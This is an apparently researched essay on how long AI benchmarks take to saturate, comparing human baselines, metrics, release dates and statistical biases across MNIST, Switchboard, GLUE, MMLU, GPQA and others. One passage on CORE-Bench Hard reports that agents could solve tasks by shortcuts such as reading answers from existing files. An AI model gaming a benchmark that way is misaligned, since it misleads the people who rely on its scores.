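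Age looks more important in the team's regression, which predicts the index from many properties at once, including age, number of items, citations, language and type of answer. Age and number of items had the most consistent effects, and the model explained about 88% of the variation. A regression can show an effect that a simple comparison misses, because it adjusts for other differences between old and new benchmarks. However, a model with this many terms can fit 60 cases closely and still predict new ones poorly.

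The effect of size is partly built into *S*, because the formula includes *n*. Two benchmarks with identical scores get different values if one has more items. In the example of 0.92 and 0.90, cutting the benchmark from 10,000 items to 1,000 raises *S* from 0.78 to 0.93. The regression's finding that larger benchmarks have lower values is therefore weak evidence for the advice to write larger tests, though the advice is still sound because more items reduce sampling error.

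Several features that people expect to protect a benchmark made no clear difference:

- Benchmarks with hidden test answers had a similar index to public ones, though only four of the 60 were hidden, far too few to settle the matter.
- Free-form answers offered no visible advantage over multiple choice, in groups of 31 and 28 that were similar in age.
- Multilingual benchmarks were saturated less often than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
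- Benchmarks with many citations had a higher index, until the team took age into account.

Benchmarks written by experts did somewhat better than others of similar age. The team thinks expert design may have helped, though age still complicates the comparison.

### What a snapshot by age can show about intervals

Most of these hypotheses are about speed. The first, for instance, is that public benchmarks "saturate faster" than private ones. The index can't directly test any of them because it describes a benchmark's state on a single day. A saturated benchmark that is 70 months old may have saturated after ten months or after 69.

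A snapshot still puts a limit on each benchmark's time to saturation. A benchmark that is saturated at 20 months old took at most 20 months, and one that is still unsaturated at 70 months old has lasted at least 70. The published shares therefore mean that 42.9% of the youngest group saturated in less than two years, while 45.5% of the oldest group lasted for more than five.

The first half confirms that short lifetimes are common among recent benchmarks, and the second shows that they were far from universal among older ones. No single typical lifetime fits the data. If every benchmark lasted three years, none of the youngest group would be saturated and all of the oldest would be.

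The figure for the oldest group may be too high. Many leaderboards are out of date, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge, and some list few of the newest models. If the top five on an old leaderboard come from different years, their scores may be far apart even though today's best models would all score the same.

The snapshot can't show whether lifetimes have become shorter. Suppose that in every year 55% of new benchmarks last five months and the other 45% last more than ten years. If the benchmarks under 24 months old are spread evenly by age, about 44% of them will be saturated, compared with 55% of those over 60 months. The team found almost exactly these shares, even though lifetimes in this example stay the same. A real shortening could also produce them, because newer benchmarks would reach the saturation rate of older ones sooner. The selection of benchmarks could have the same effect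 if companies stopped reporting old ones that had saturated.

### Fifty-two reasoning benchmarks and an 80% line

Deveci and Ataman, who presented their paper as a poster at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, used a simpler test with a fixed threshold of 80%. Models had passed it on 27 of 52 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into seven types of reasoning, including mathematics, programming and reading comprehension.

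Of the 25 benchmarks still below 80%, 23 (92%) date from 2024 or 2025. Deveci and Ataman read this as a sign of rapid saturation, and in a later summary Deveci calls the rate "unprecedented". But almost any short or medium lifetime would lead to a similar figure. If every benchmark since 1990 had taken exactly 20 months to reach 80%, all those still below it in August 2025 would date from 2024 or 2025. The pattern supports lifetimes of around two years or less for many benchmarks, but the study doesn't show that the rate is unprecedented because it doesn't compare it with earlier rates.

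A benchmark's age is also related to what it tests. Most of the benchmarks that had reached 80% test commonsense, mathematics, general knowledge or reading comprehension. Few that test programming, or skills specific to language models such as tool use, had reached that score. After 2023, the companies adopted many new benchmarks for programming and tool use, but no new ones for reading comprehension or commonsense. The benchmarks still below 80% may therefore be recent partly because the companies had moved on to different kinds of task.

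The two older exceptions are ActivityNet and EgoSchema, which both test video understanding. The ActivityNet paper dates from 2015, and a decade later none of these companies had reported reaching 80% on the benchmark. Their latest models may be able to reach it, because companies don't report every benchmark for every model. Deveci and Ataman also left out more than 200 benchmarks used for other companies' models, to keep the comparison manageable.

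Their one checkable prediction was that many of the 25 would probably pass 80% within one or two years. Anyone who recorded when each one did would have the intervals that the original study lacks.

### What a saturated benchmark can still measure

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that dropping saturated benchmarks wastes information. To find out how much, they kept working with one, CORE-Bench Hard, in which an AI agent gets the code and data of a published scientific paper and has to reproduce a result. The agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools.

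The researchers reviewed the logs of successful and failed attempts and found errors, such as wrong answers in the key, in 15 of the benchmark's 45 tasks. They also found 20 tasks that an agent could solve by a shortcut, such as reading the answer from an existing file. These faults had been hard to notice earlier because weaker agents rarely got far enough to run into them. A score close to the ceiling on the original version therefore partly reflected the faults.

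After repairs, the new version had 39 tasks and was also saturated. The best agent solved all 39, and five others solved 38. By the formula of Akhtar and colleagues, the index would be about 0.85. Two agents also solved every task in a set of 19 that came mostly from other fields, such as physics and engineering. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large. A perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 91% on 39 tasks and 83% on 19.

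GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at its "high" setting both solved 38 tasks, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Five agents that ran the tasks repeatedly succeeded 93% of the time on average, but their stated confidence averaged only 32.1%. None distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing would.

The comparison of scaffolds matters most for measuring the time from release to saturation. At its medium setting, GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% of the tasks with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool, but only 51.3% with another scaffold, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 100% with CORE-Agent and 82.1% with a scaffold called OpenCode. A leaderboard that listed GPT-5.4 only with CORE-Agent would have shown it far below the ceiling. The recorded date of saturation can therefore depend on when somebody combines a model with a suitable scaffold, which may be months after the model's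 release.

Even systems with equal scores can have different abilities. With Claude Opus 4.5, two scaffolds each solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks, but on 12 of those tasks only one of the two succeeded.

The team also tested whether agents helped people with this kind of work. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* estimates that the sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long. The true ratio may be higher, because five of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help beyond the initial setup. The experiment was small and the researchers were their own test subjects, but it measured a practical benefit that a score of 97% doesn't establish.

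### The few intervals that anyone has stated

For actual intervals, there are only single figures and estimates in other work from the same period.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper about the economics of AI evaluation, repeats the 2023 BIG-Bench paper's claim that systems reached superhuman performance on SuperGLUE within 18 months of its introduction. This is hard to reconcile with other accounts. Contextual AI states that SuperGLUE saturated faster than GLUE, and the Dynabench team wrote that GLUE lasted only about a year. Either SuperGLUE took much less than 18 months, or GLUE lasted longer than the Dynabench team wrote. Voronoi's dates for GLUE, 2018 and 2020, would allow for a longer life.

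On a podcast from Epoch AI, the host estimated that most benchmarks now last for months, and very good ones for a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the organisation's benchmarking team, gave the example of GPQA, a durable benchmark that came out at the end of 2023 and, in his view, was only really saturated in the winter of 2025. This spoken estimate can be checked against the top five GPQA Diamond scores printed by Akhtar and colleagues, which range from 82.9% to 87.7%. Those scores and the number of items they list give an index of 0.80. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, so by this measure GPQA Diamond lasted at most 27 months, which fits Burnham's estimate. The first model had passed the human baseline after 13 months.

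Burnham also described three jumps in what models could do, which came around GPT-4, with the first reasoning models, and when coding agents began to work reliably. Some mathematics benchmarks saturated as soon as o1, an early reasoning model, came out, but GPQA did not. If saturation comes in such waves, a benchmark's lifetime depends heavily on how long before the next wave it is released, so one test could last two years and an equally hard one two months.

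The interval from release to saturation can even be zero. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer at Epoch AI, was building MirrorCode, a benchmark on which an AI system has to rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. Many of his early tasks were saturated before he released anything. An interval counted from publication leaves out the months or years spent preparing the benchmark, so two teams with equally difficult questions would record different lifetimes if one took six months longer to publish.

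*Killed by LLM*, the list of beaten benchmarks, is closer to a collection of benchmark lifetimes, but it is informal. R0bk, who created it, calls the website "a bit of fun" and the data a best-effort attempt.

Fitting a curve to the best scores over time could supply dates where results are missing. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the scores on five benchmarks. The best curve for GPQA Diamond levels off at 92% and fits much better than a line. For MMLU, all three fit about equally well. The best curve for HumanEval levels off at 104%, and a straight line fits GSM8K and MATH best, although scores cannot exceed 100%. With only seven to ten points per benchmark, a date calculated from one of these curves would be little more than a guess. Krakauer writes that benchmarks now saturate in months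 rather than decades, but does not give a time from release to saturation for any of the five.

Epoch AI's quantitative work addresses a related question, the speed of AI progress. Ho and colleagues, funded by Google DeepMind, showed that their method of combining benchmarks into a common scale can detect sudden accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The researchers warn that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and that few benchmarks stay useful across enough models to measure it.

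Faster progress doesn't necessarily shorten benchmark lifetimes, because people can write harder tests. If models and benchmarks are measured on a common scale, a benchmark's lifetime is roughly the gap between the best model at release and the level needed to saturate the test, divided by the speed of progress. If the gap is 20 points and models gain 10 points a year, the benchmark lasts two years. If models gain 20 points a year, it lasts one year, but a harder benchmark with a 40-point gap would still last two.

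## How long were the intervals, and how far do they depend on definitions?

A benchmark's measured lifetime depends on the start and end points chosen. For the time to human level, the table counts months from the benchmark's first appearance to the first reported result that matches or beats its most often quoted human baseline.

| Benchmark | Released | Human baseline | Baseline first matched | Months |
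|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | March 1992 | 5.9% of words wrong | October 2016 | 295 |
| MNIST | 1994 | 0.2% of images wrong | 2018 | about 290 |
| ImageNet | June 2009 | 5.1% of images wrong, with five guesses each | February 2015 | 68 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 82.3% exact matches | January 2018 | 19 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | average score of 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | June 2018 | 86.8% exact matches | March 2019 | 9 |
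| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | average score of 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8% | December 2023 | 39 |
| MATH | March 2021 | 90% | May 2024 | 38 |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 81.2% | December 2024 | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | about 60% for the average test-taker | by February 2026 | at most 11 |

By this measure, SuperGLUE lasted six months longer than GLUE, although Contextual AI wrote that SuperGLUE had saturated faster. Systems matched people on SQuAD 2.0 in 2019, so the 2018 date in Voronoi's combined SQuAD row must refer to SQuAD 1.1.

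Every entry depends on choices that others could reasonably have made differently. Some move a date by weeks and others by decades.

### Benchmarks without a comparable human score

Four newer benchmarks don't fit in the table. Three have no comparable human score, and on the fourth, ARC-AGI-3, the result depends on how the testers run the model.

| Benchmark | Released | Human score | Latest status |
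|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | none stated | 76.8% in February 2026; Epoch AI has rated it "Flawed" |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | none stated | 38.3% in Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | none for this tier | 97.6% in September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | people solve every environment | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of the benchmark's hardest problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score rose from about 5% at launch to 97.6% in September 2026, when Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 therefore lasted at most 14 months if saturation means a score of 90%, but nobody can say when models reached human level.

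The nearest human figure is 35%, for FrontierMath in general. It appears in a table by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that added human scores to the common scale of Ho and colleagues. Forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access, and 35% is the share of problems they solved collectively. The figure would presumably be lower for a single mathematician and might be higher for a team given a month.

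### When the clock starts

Switchboard has at least three possible release dates. Its creators presented the corpus in a conference paper in March 1992. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites that paper and a second release, whose catalogue number dates it to 1997. A third possible date is 2000, because systems matched people on a small set of conversations from an evaluation that NIST, the US standards institute, held that year.

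If a benchmark is a fixed set of test items, the interval should start in 2000, which shortens it from 295 months to about 195. An earlier start can be defended because researchers were already testing systems on other Switchboard conversations. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives error rates of 43% for a good system in 1995, 19.3% for one in 2000 and 8.0% for IBM's own in 2015. The task is therefore older than the test set, and an interval that starts in 1992 measures how long the task lasted.

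MNIST is usually dated to 1998, the year of its best-known paper, but the dataset existed by the summer of 1994. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019), a reconstruction of how MNIST was made, also cites it with the 1994 date. Counting from 1994 adds about 48 months to the interval. For ImageNet, counting from the first annual competition in 2010 instead of the 2009 paper shortens the interval by about a year.

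Newer benchmarks usually appear online as preprints months before formal publication. GLUE's preprint came out in April 2018, but it appeared at a major conference in May 2019, one month before systems passed the human baseline. Counting from conference presentation would shorten GLUE's interval from 14 months to one and SuperGLUE's from 20 months to 13. The preprint date is the better choice because researchers start working on a benchmark as soon as they can download it, but anyone who copies dates from a bibliography can easily use the formal publication date by mistake.

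### MNIST's unmeasured human score

MNIST's long interval is half of the evidence that benchmarks once lasted for more than 20 years, but its human baseline is weakly supported. *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2007) notes that the human error rate of about 0.2% is an estimate and that nobody had measured it on the whole test set.

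The test set has 10,000 images, so 0.2% is 20 mistakes. In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber) reported a system that made 23. The paper described this as "close to" human performance, and a survey, *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), called the result human-competitive. Under a strict rule, 23 mistakes doesn't meet the 20-mistake threshold. But a count of about 20 has a standard error of between four and five, so the difference of three means little.

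If the 2012 result counts, the interval from 1994 is about 18 years instead of about 24. This may be where Meta AI's figure of 18 years came from.

The 0.2% itself may be far too low. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, one of the first papers on MNIST, describes how LeCun, Jackel and colleagues built the dataset by mixing two sets of digits collected by NIST, one from paid census workers and the other from high-school students. The students' writing was much harder to read and included some very ambiguous digits. About half of the MNIST test images come from the students.

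People reportedly misread 1.5% of the students' digits. If they misread the same share of the students' half of MNIST and none of the other half, their overall error rate would be 0.75%. The best system in the paper by LeCun and colleagues, a committee of three neural networks, had an error rate of 0.7%. By that baseline, systems matched people within about a year of MNIST's creation.

The 1.5% figure is hard to reconcile with 0.2%, and the interval is about one year using the first and about 24 years using the second. But the 1.5% comes from different images in a different format, and some of those errors may have been mistakes in the answer key, so it doesn't prove that MNIST was an easy benchmark in the 1990s.

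LeCun and colleagues also mention an older benchmark that is missing from the charts. Their laboratory had collected 1,200 digits from 12 cooperative friends, but recognisers soon passed 99% accuracy, so the team abandoned the set as too easy.

### Three measurements of human error on Switchboard

Switchboard's human baseline is better supported, because two companies measured it independently. Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

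For years, the usual figure for human error in transcribing conversation was 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) traced it to a "personal communication" with no surviving source, so they measured the rate themselves at Microsoft. The company sent recordings to a transcription firm each week, and one week the researchers added the test conversations without telling the transcribers. One person typed a transcript and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9%, against 5.8% for Microsoft's new system. A month earlier, in *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, the team had reported 6.2% for its system.

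IBM's researchers thought a human error rate of 5.9% sounded high. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers work independently, listening to each recording three or four times, and had a fourth check the results. The checked transcripts had error rates of 5.6%, 5.2% and 5.1%. IBM's system had reached 5.5%, better than one of the three transcribers, but the researchers used the best transcriber as the standard and concluded that machines hadn't yet matched humans.

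Microsoft's system reached 5.1% five months later. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) sensibly concluded in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* that human performance is a range that depends on how much effort people make.

| Human word error rate | Where it comes from | First system to match it | Change in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | Microsoft's transcription firm | October 2016 | – |
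| 5.6% | the weakest of IBM's three transcribers | March 2017 | 5 months longer |
| 5.1% | the best of the three | August 2017 | 10 months longer |
| 4% | the old figure without a source | not by June 2022 | at least 68 months longer |

The last row uses 4.3% as the best published error rate, from *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022). If the old figure had not been replaced, Switchboard would still have counted as unbeaten thirty years after its release.

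The first crossing was also narrow. The test has about 21,400 words, so the gap between 5.9% and 5.8% is about 21 words, and Xiong and colleagues later wrote that the difference was not statistically significant. The 5.8% comes from a February 2017 revision of the 2016 report, so a cautious reader could date the crossing four months later. Neither point matters much for an interval of 16 or 24 years.

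It is less clear what the crossing means. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appear in the training data, some of them in as many as eight conversations, and that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns. On CallHome, a companion set of calls between friends and relatives, Microsoft measured human error at 11.3% and IBM measured it at 6.8%. Microsoft's system got 11.0% of the words wrong, which is slightly better than human level by Microsoft's measurement but much worse by IBM's.

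### Human baselines on the language tests

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined how researchers had produced the human scores for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two benchmarks of natural language understanding (NLU). At least one of the five best systems on SuperGLUE's leaderboard beat people on six of its ten tasks, but the comparison had several faults.

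For six of the ten tasks, people answered 100 randomly chosen questions, while systems answered the whole set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, those 100 were only 3% of the test. People got 89% of them right, with a standard error of about 3 points, and the best system scored 92.4%. The system's lead is therefore about as large as the error expected from chance.

The methods for measuring human performance also varied from task to task. *SuperGLUE* (2019) describes a fairly careful procedure in which workers trained on up to 30 examples, only the better half went on to the main task, and the human answer was the majority vote of five people. These workers earned $23.75 an hour, while those on ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task in the same collection, earned about $3.60. The human score on WiC, a task about word meanings, is an average over individuals. This usually gives a lower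 baseline than a majority vote, which removes individual mistakes.

Some of the official answers are wrong or inconsistent. In one question about what changes an object's motion, "mass of the object" is marked correct and "the object's mass" is marked wrong. A system trained on thousands of similar examples may learn the patterns behind such answers, while a person who reads the question carefully loses the point.

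Declerck and colleagues concluded that there is no real evidence that language models had superhuman abilities. They also couldn't conclude that models lacked such abilities, because nobody had repeated the comparisons under fair conditions. They are right to be cautious, but most of the faults they list lower the human score, so a fairer test would probably have shown models passing that score later.

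A small error in the human baseline could change SuperGLUE's interval a lot. The human average is 89.8. Google's T5 model scored 88.9 in October 2019, five months after the benchmark's release, but scores then barely rose for over a year, until two systems passed 90 around the start of 2021. Given such small samples, the human average could easily be off by a point. If it had been 88.9, SuperGLUE would have lasted five months instead of 20. Contextual AI may also have had T5's score in mind when it described the benchmark as saturating so quickly.

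GLUE had no official human baseline for its first year. Researchers published one in May 2019, a month before systems passed it. The human baseline also came late in a 2011 competition in recognising traffic signs. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, the two best teams in the online round had error rates of 1.02% and 1.03%, and the organisers revealed only afterwards that the human error rate was 1.19%.

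ImageNet's human baseline comes from even fewer people. One person practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. A second, with less practice, labelled 258 and got 12% wrong. Using the second person's score would move the crossing about 15 months earlier, to late 2013, when that year's competition winner had an error rate of 11.7%. The first person's score is the better baseline, but it has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the first system to beat it did so by less than 0.2 points. If the true human error rate were 4.5%, the crossing would move from February to December 2015.

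### A doctoral student or an olympiad medallist

The baselines for knowledge and mathematics tests may be measured accurately, but people disagree about whose score counts as human level. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorted published baselines into groups, from average people to top performers, and its table gives two human scores for several benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Lower baseline | Higher baseline | Interval, lower | Interval, higher |
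|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 34.5%, crowd workers | 89.8%, estimate for experts | 0 months | 39 months |
| MATH | 40%, a computer-science doctoral student | 90%, a three-time olympiad gold medallist | 15 months | 38 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7%, experts recruited by OpenAI | 81.2%, experts in the original paper | 10 months | 13 months |

On MMLU, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in the paper that introduced the benchmark, so systems were already ahead of the crowd workers on the day of release. The benchmark's creators estimated the expert figure of 89.8% from exam results. It covers 57 subjects, which no single person has mastered, so a system that reached it was matching an estimate of the combined performance of specialists in different subjects.

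On MATH, each baseline is one person's score on 20 problems. The student got 8 right and the medallist got 18. With so few problems, the medallist's 90% has a standard error of almost 7 points. Google's Minerva model passed the student in June 2022 with 50.3%, and systems passed the medallist almost two years later. Neither person is an obviously correct standard, because most adults would do worse than the student and the medallist's mistakes were arithmetic slips.

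Both GPQA scores come from people with doctoral-level training in the right subject, and switching between them changes the interval by only three months. The same table has a score of 21.9% for skilled people from other fields, which is below the 25% expected from random guessing among four answers. The Diamond subset consists largely of questions that such people got wrong, so their low score partly reflects how the benchmark's creators chose the questions.

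The length of an interval also depends on whether the human baseline describes one person or a group. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the average crowd worker scored 77%, while a panel scored 98% because a puzzle counted as solved if at least two members solved it. On ARC-AGI-2, people collectively solved every puzzle. Systems passed the average test-taker within 11 months, but the best score in February 2026 was 84.6%, so the interval had not yet ended by the group standard.

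The table also helps supply a human score for GSM8K, which the Contextual AI chart included without stating one. In a published result, qualified annotators with at least a bachelor's degree got 96.8% of the problems right, though Contextual AI may have used another number.

### Changing the metric

SQuAD 1.1 has two official metrics. Exact match gives credit only if the system's answer exactly matches one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference answer is "1998" and a system answers "June 1998", the exact-match score is 0. The F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67, because half of the system's words are right and the system found all of the reference words.

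Systems passed the human exact-match score of 82.3% in January 2018 but did not pass the human F1 score of 91.2% until that autumn, so choosing F1 adds eight or nine months to the 19-month interval. The difference makes sense because people who understand a passage still disagree about which words to include in an answer. Exact match counts these disagreements as errors, but systems can learn the annotators' habits from the training data.

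The human score on SQuAD 1.1 also changed. The original paper gives 77.0% for exact match and 86.8% for F1, but the leaderboard later used higher figures. Systems passed 77.0% in mid-2017, about a year after release. The change in the human score may be why Stanford HAI dates the crossing to 2017 and Voronoi to 2018. Even the higher figures may be too low because, as Declerck and colleagues note, they were calculated by comparing one person's answer to each question with the other people's answers.

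On SQuAD 2.0 the metric makes no difference. The same system passed both human scores in March 2019.

### Changing the conditions of the run

A model's score also depends on the software around it and the number of attempts it gets. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports two scores, published on the same day, for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a standard set-up that treats every company's models alike, and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in memory.

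By a 90% threshold, ARC-AGI-3 either lasted less than six months or was still unbeaten in September 2026, depending on which score is used. ARC Prize compares models using the standard set-up, which is the right choice for a leaderboard. The other score is better suited to dating saturation, because the question is when some system could first do the task. But the curves for older benchmarks don't consistently use one kind of score either, and mixing the two would distort comparisons between benchmarks.

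The same issue affects MMLU and MATH. Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to pass the 89.8% baseline on MMLU, scoring 90.0% in December 2023 with a method that compares 32 attempts at each question. With the usual five worked examples and one attempt, it scored 83.7%. On MATH, a specialised version of Gemini reached 91.1% in May 2024 by generating 256 solutions to each problem and picking the most promising. If only general models with a single attempt count, the first to cross was OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, which lengthens the MATH interval from 38 months to 42.

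### Changing the questions

Corrections to a benchmark can affect both ends of the interval. In June 2026, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected tier has 43 problems instead of 50. Astra's score of 97.6% corresponds to 42 of the 43. If the seven missing problems had stayed in with wrong answers in the key, the same performance would have scored 42 out of 50, or 84%, which is below a 90% threshold.

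The correction also creates a second possible release date. Tier 4 took at most 14 months to saturate if measured from July 2025, but three months if measured from the release of the corrected set. The longer figure is more informative because most of the problems had been in use since 2025. A database that lists the two versions separately would also include the three-month interval, which is a poor indication of how hard the questions were.

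SWE-bench Verified has the opposite problem, since its faulty items are still in place. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. These make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a programmer who solved every problem correctly would score no more than about 84%.

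The best score from February 2026, 76.8%, is much closer to saturation than it looks, because the ceiling is 84%. A model could cross a 90% threshold only by reproducing the particular solutions that the tests accept. OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a late crossing on this benchmark might show memorisation instead of ability.

### Does a rough baseline matter?

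Wei and colleagues (2025) criticised human scores more broadly. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary of their paper, existing baselines are not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. The Lab accepts that this criticism applies to its own data, in which most groups of people have scores on only two to four benchmarks.

An imprecise human baseline arguably matters little if scores are rising fast. When systems go from 40% to 95% in a year, a five-point error in the baseline changes the date when they reach it by about a month. The error in the date is roughly the error in the baseline divided by how fast scores are rising at that point. The next table shows this error for four benchmarks. The lower SuperGLUE figure is T5's score, which lies within the likely error of the human average.

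| Benchmark | Two possible baselines | Difference | Time between crossings | Points a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 69.7% and 81.2% | 11.5 points | 3 months | 3.8 |
| MATH | 40% and 90% | 50 points | 23 months | 2.2 |
| Switchboard | 5.9% and 5.1% error | 0.8 points | 10 months | 0.08 |
| SuperGLUE | 88.9 and 89.8 | 0.9 points | 15 months | 0.06 |

How much an error in the human baseline changes the interval depends on how fast scores were rising near that baseline, which can be far slower than the average over the benchmark's life. GPQA's baseline could be wrong by more than ten points without changing the interval by much. On SuperGLUE, scores rose very quickly at first but very slowly just below human level, so an error in the baseline could change the interval considerably.

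Scores rose almost as slowly on Switchboard, but the error matters less there because the interval is much longer. Ten months is about 3% of Switchboard's 295-month interval, while 15 months is three quarters of SuperGLUE's 20-month interval.

A current example is SimpleBench, a set of common-sense trick questions whose human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that models had climbed close to this score over the previous year and a half. If they keep approaching it slowly, when they pass it will depend heavily on which nine people were tested.

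### Which intervals are stable

The final table gives the range of intervals for each benchmark when one choice changes at a time and the others keep their original values. It excludes baselines that are no better than guessing. It also excludes conference dates, because the preprint date is clearly the better starting point.

| Benchmark | Usual interval, in months | Range | What moves it most |
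|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 9 | 9 to about 13 | human baseline |
| GPQA Diamond | 13 | 10 to 13 | human baseline |
| GLUE | 14 | about 14 | – |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 19 | about 13 to 28 | human baseline, metric |
| SuperGLUE | 20 | 5 to 20 or more | human baseline |
| MATH | 38 | 15 to 42 | human baseline |
| MMLU | 39 | 0 to more than 39 | human baseline |
| ImageNet | 68 | 53 to 78 | human baseline |
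| MNIST | about 290 | about 12 to 290 | human baseline |
| Switchboard | 295 | about 195 to more than 360 | start date, human baseline |

Only GLUE, SQuAD 2.0 and GPQA Diamond have intervals that change by no more than a few months when the definition changes. On GLUE, the score rose from below the human average to more than a point above it within weeks, so a slightly different baseline would hardly have changed the crossing date. On SQuAD 2.0, a baseline one point higher would have delayed the crossing only until the summer of 2019.

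The intervals for ImageNet and Switchboard can change by one or several years depending on the definition, but they are long under every definition. ImageNet took at least four years, and Switchboard at least 16. SQuAD 1.1 lasted between one year and a little over two. A single number for SuperGLUE, MATH or MMLU is misleading unless the baseline is given with it. The same is true of ARC-AGI-2, whose interval either was at most 11 months or had not ended by February 2026.

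MNIST's interval is the least stable of all. The usual figure of about two decades assumes a human error rate close to 0.2%, which nobody had measured on the full test set when researchers adopted it. That leaves Switchboard as the only benchmark here with a well-supported interval of more than ten years.

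## Are the intervals really getting shorter?

Many writers treat it as settled that the intervals are getting shorter. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts MNIST and ImageNet, which "drove progress for years", with a current cycle "compressed to months". *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) also says that benchmark turnover has accelerated, although its own estimates are about two years for GLUE, four for MMLU and two for SWE-bench Verified.

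Among the eleven benchmarks with dated human-level crossings, the median interval is about 290 months for the three released before 2016, 19 months for the five released from 2016 to 2020 and 13 months for the three released since then. This seems to show that the intervals are getting shorter, but medians like these can fall even when benchmarks last as long as they always did.

### Benchmarks too young to have lasted long

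Suppose half of all benchmarks last one year and half last five, and this never changes. At the end of 2026, someone averages the lifetimes of all the benchmarks that have saturated.

| Released in January | One-year benchmarks end | Five-year benchmarks end | Average of the finished ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | January 2021 | January 2025 | 3 years |
| 2021 | January 2022 | January 2026 | 3 years |
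| 2022 | January 2023 | January 2027 | 1 year |
| 2024 | January 2025 | January 2029 | 1 year |

The true average is three years in every row. It appears to drop to one year because the calculation leaves out the five-year benchmarks from 2022 onwards, which have not yet saturated.

Statisticians call this bias right truncation. In *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021) explain it with a sample of people who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020. Anyone in the sample whose symptoms began on 20 March had died within 16 days, and anyone whose symptoms began on 31 March had died within 5 days. The second group's average time to death is shorter even if the disease took the same course in both groups.

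*Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* adds that the bias is worse when new cases are multiplying, because a larger share of cases are recent. The bias can also persist late in an epidemic if researchers use the starting date as a predictor. A chart of benchmark lifetimes by release date uses the starting date in the same way, and Deveci and Ataman describe benchmark creation as accelerating.

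Finished cases alone can't show how large the bias is. In the invented example, every finished benchmark from January 2024 would have lasted one year whether 100%, 50% or 1% of that month's benchmarks were short-lived. Seaman and colleagues also warn that a minority of cases may take much longer than the rest, as when ventilators keep some patients alive for a long time.

Truncation affects the newest benchmarks most. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, so its interval could be at most 19 months by October 2026. MMLU, the youngest of the five benchmarks from 2016 to 2020, had been out for six years by then, so truncation can't explain why GLUE's interval is so much shorter than Switchboard's.

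### Which benchmarks people remember

Survivorship bias is a bigger problem for the comparison between GLUE and Switchboard. The 1990s benchmarks that people still mention are the ones that stayed in use, and researchers tend to keep using a benchmark while systems can still improve on it. The set of 1,200 digits that LeCun and colleagues collected from cooperative friends is a rare documented case of an old test that saturated quickly, and none of the charts includes it.

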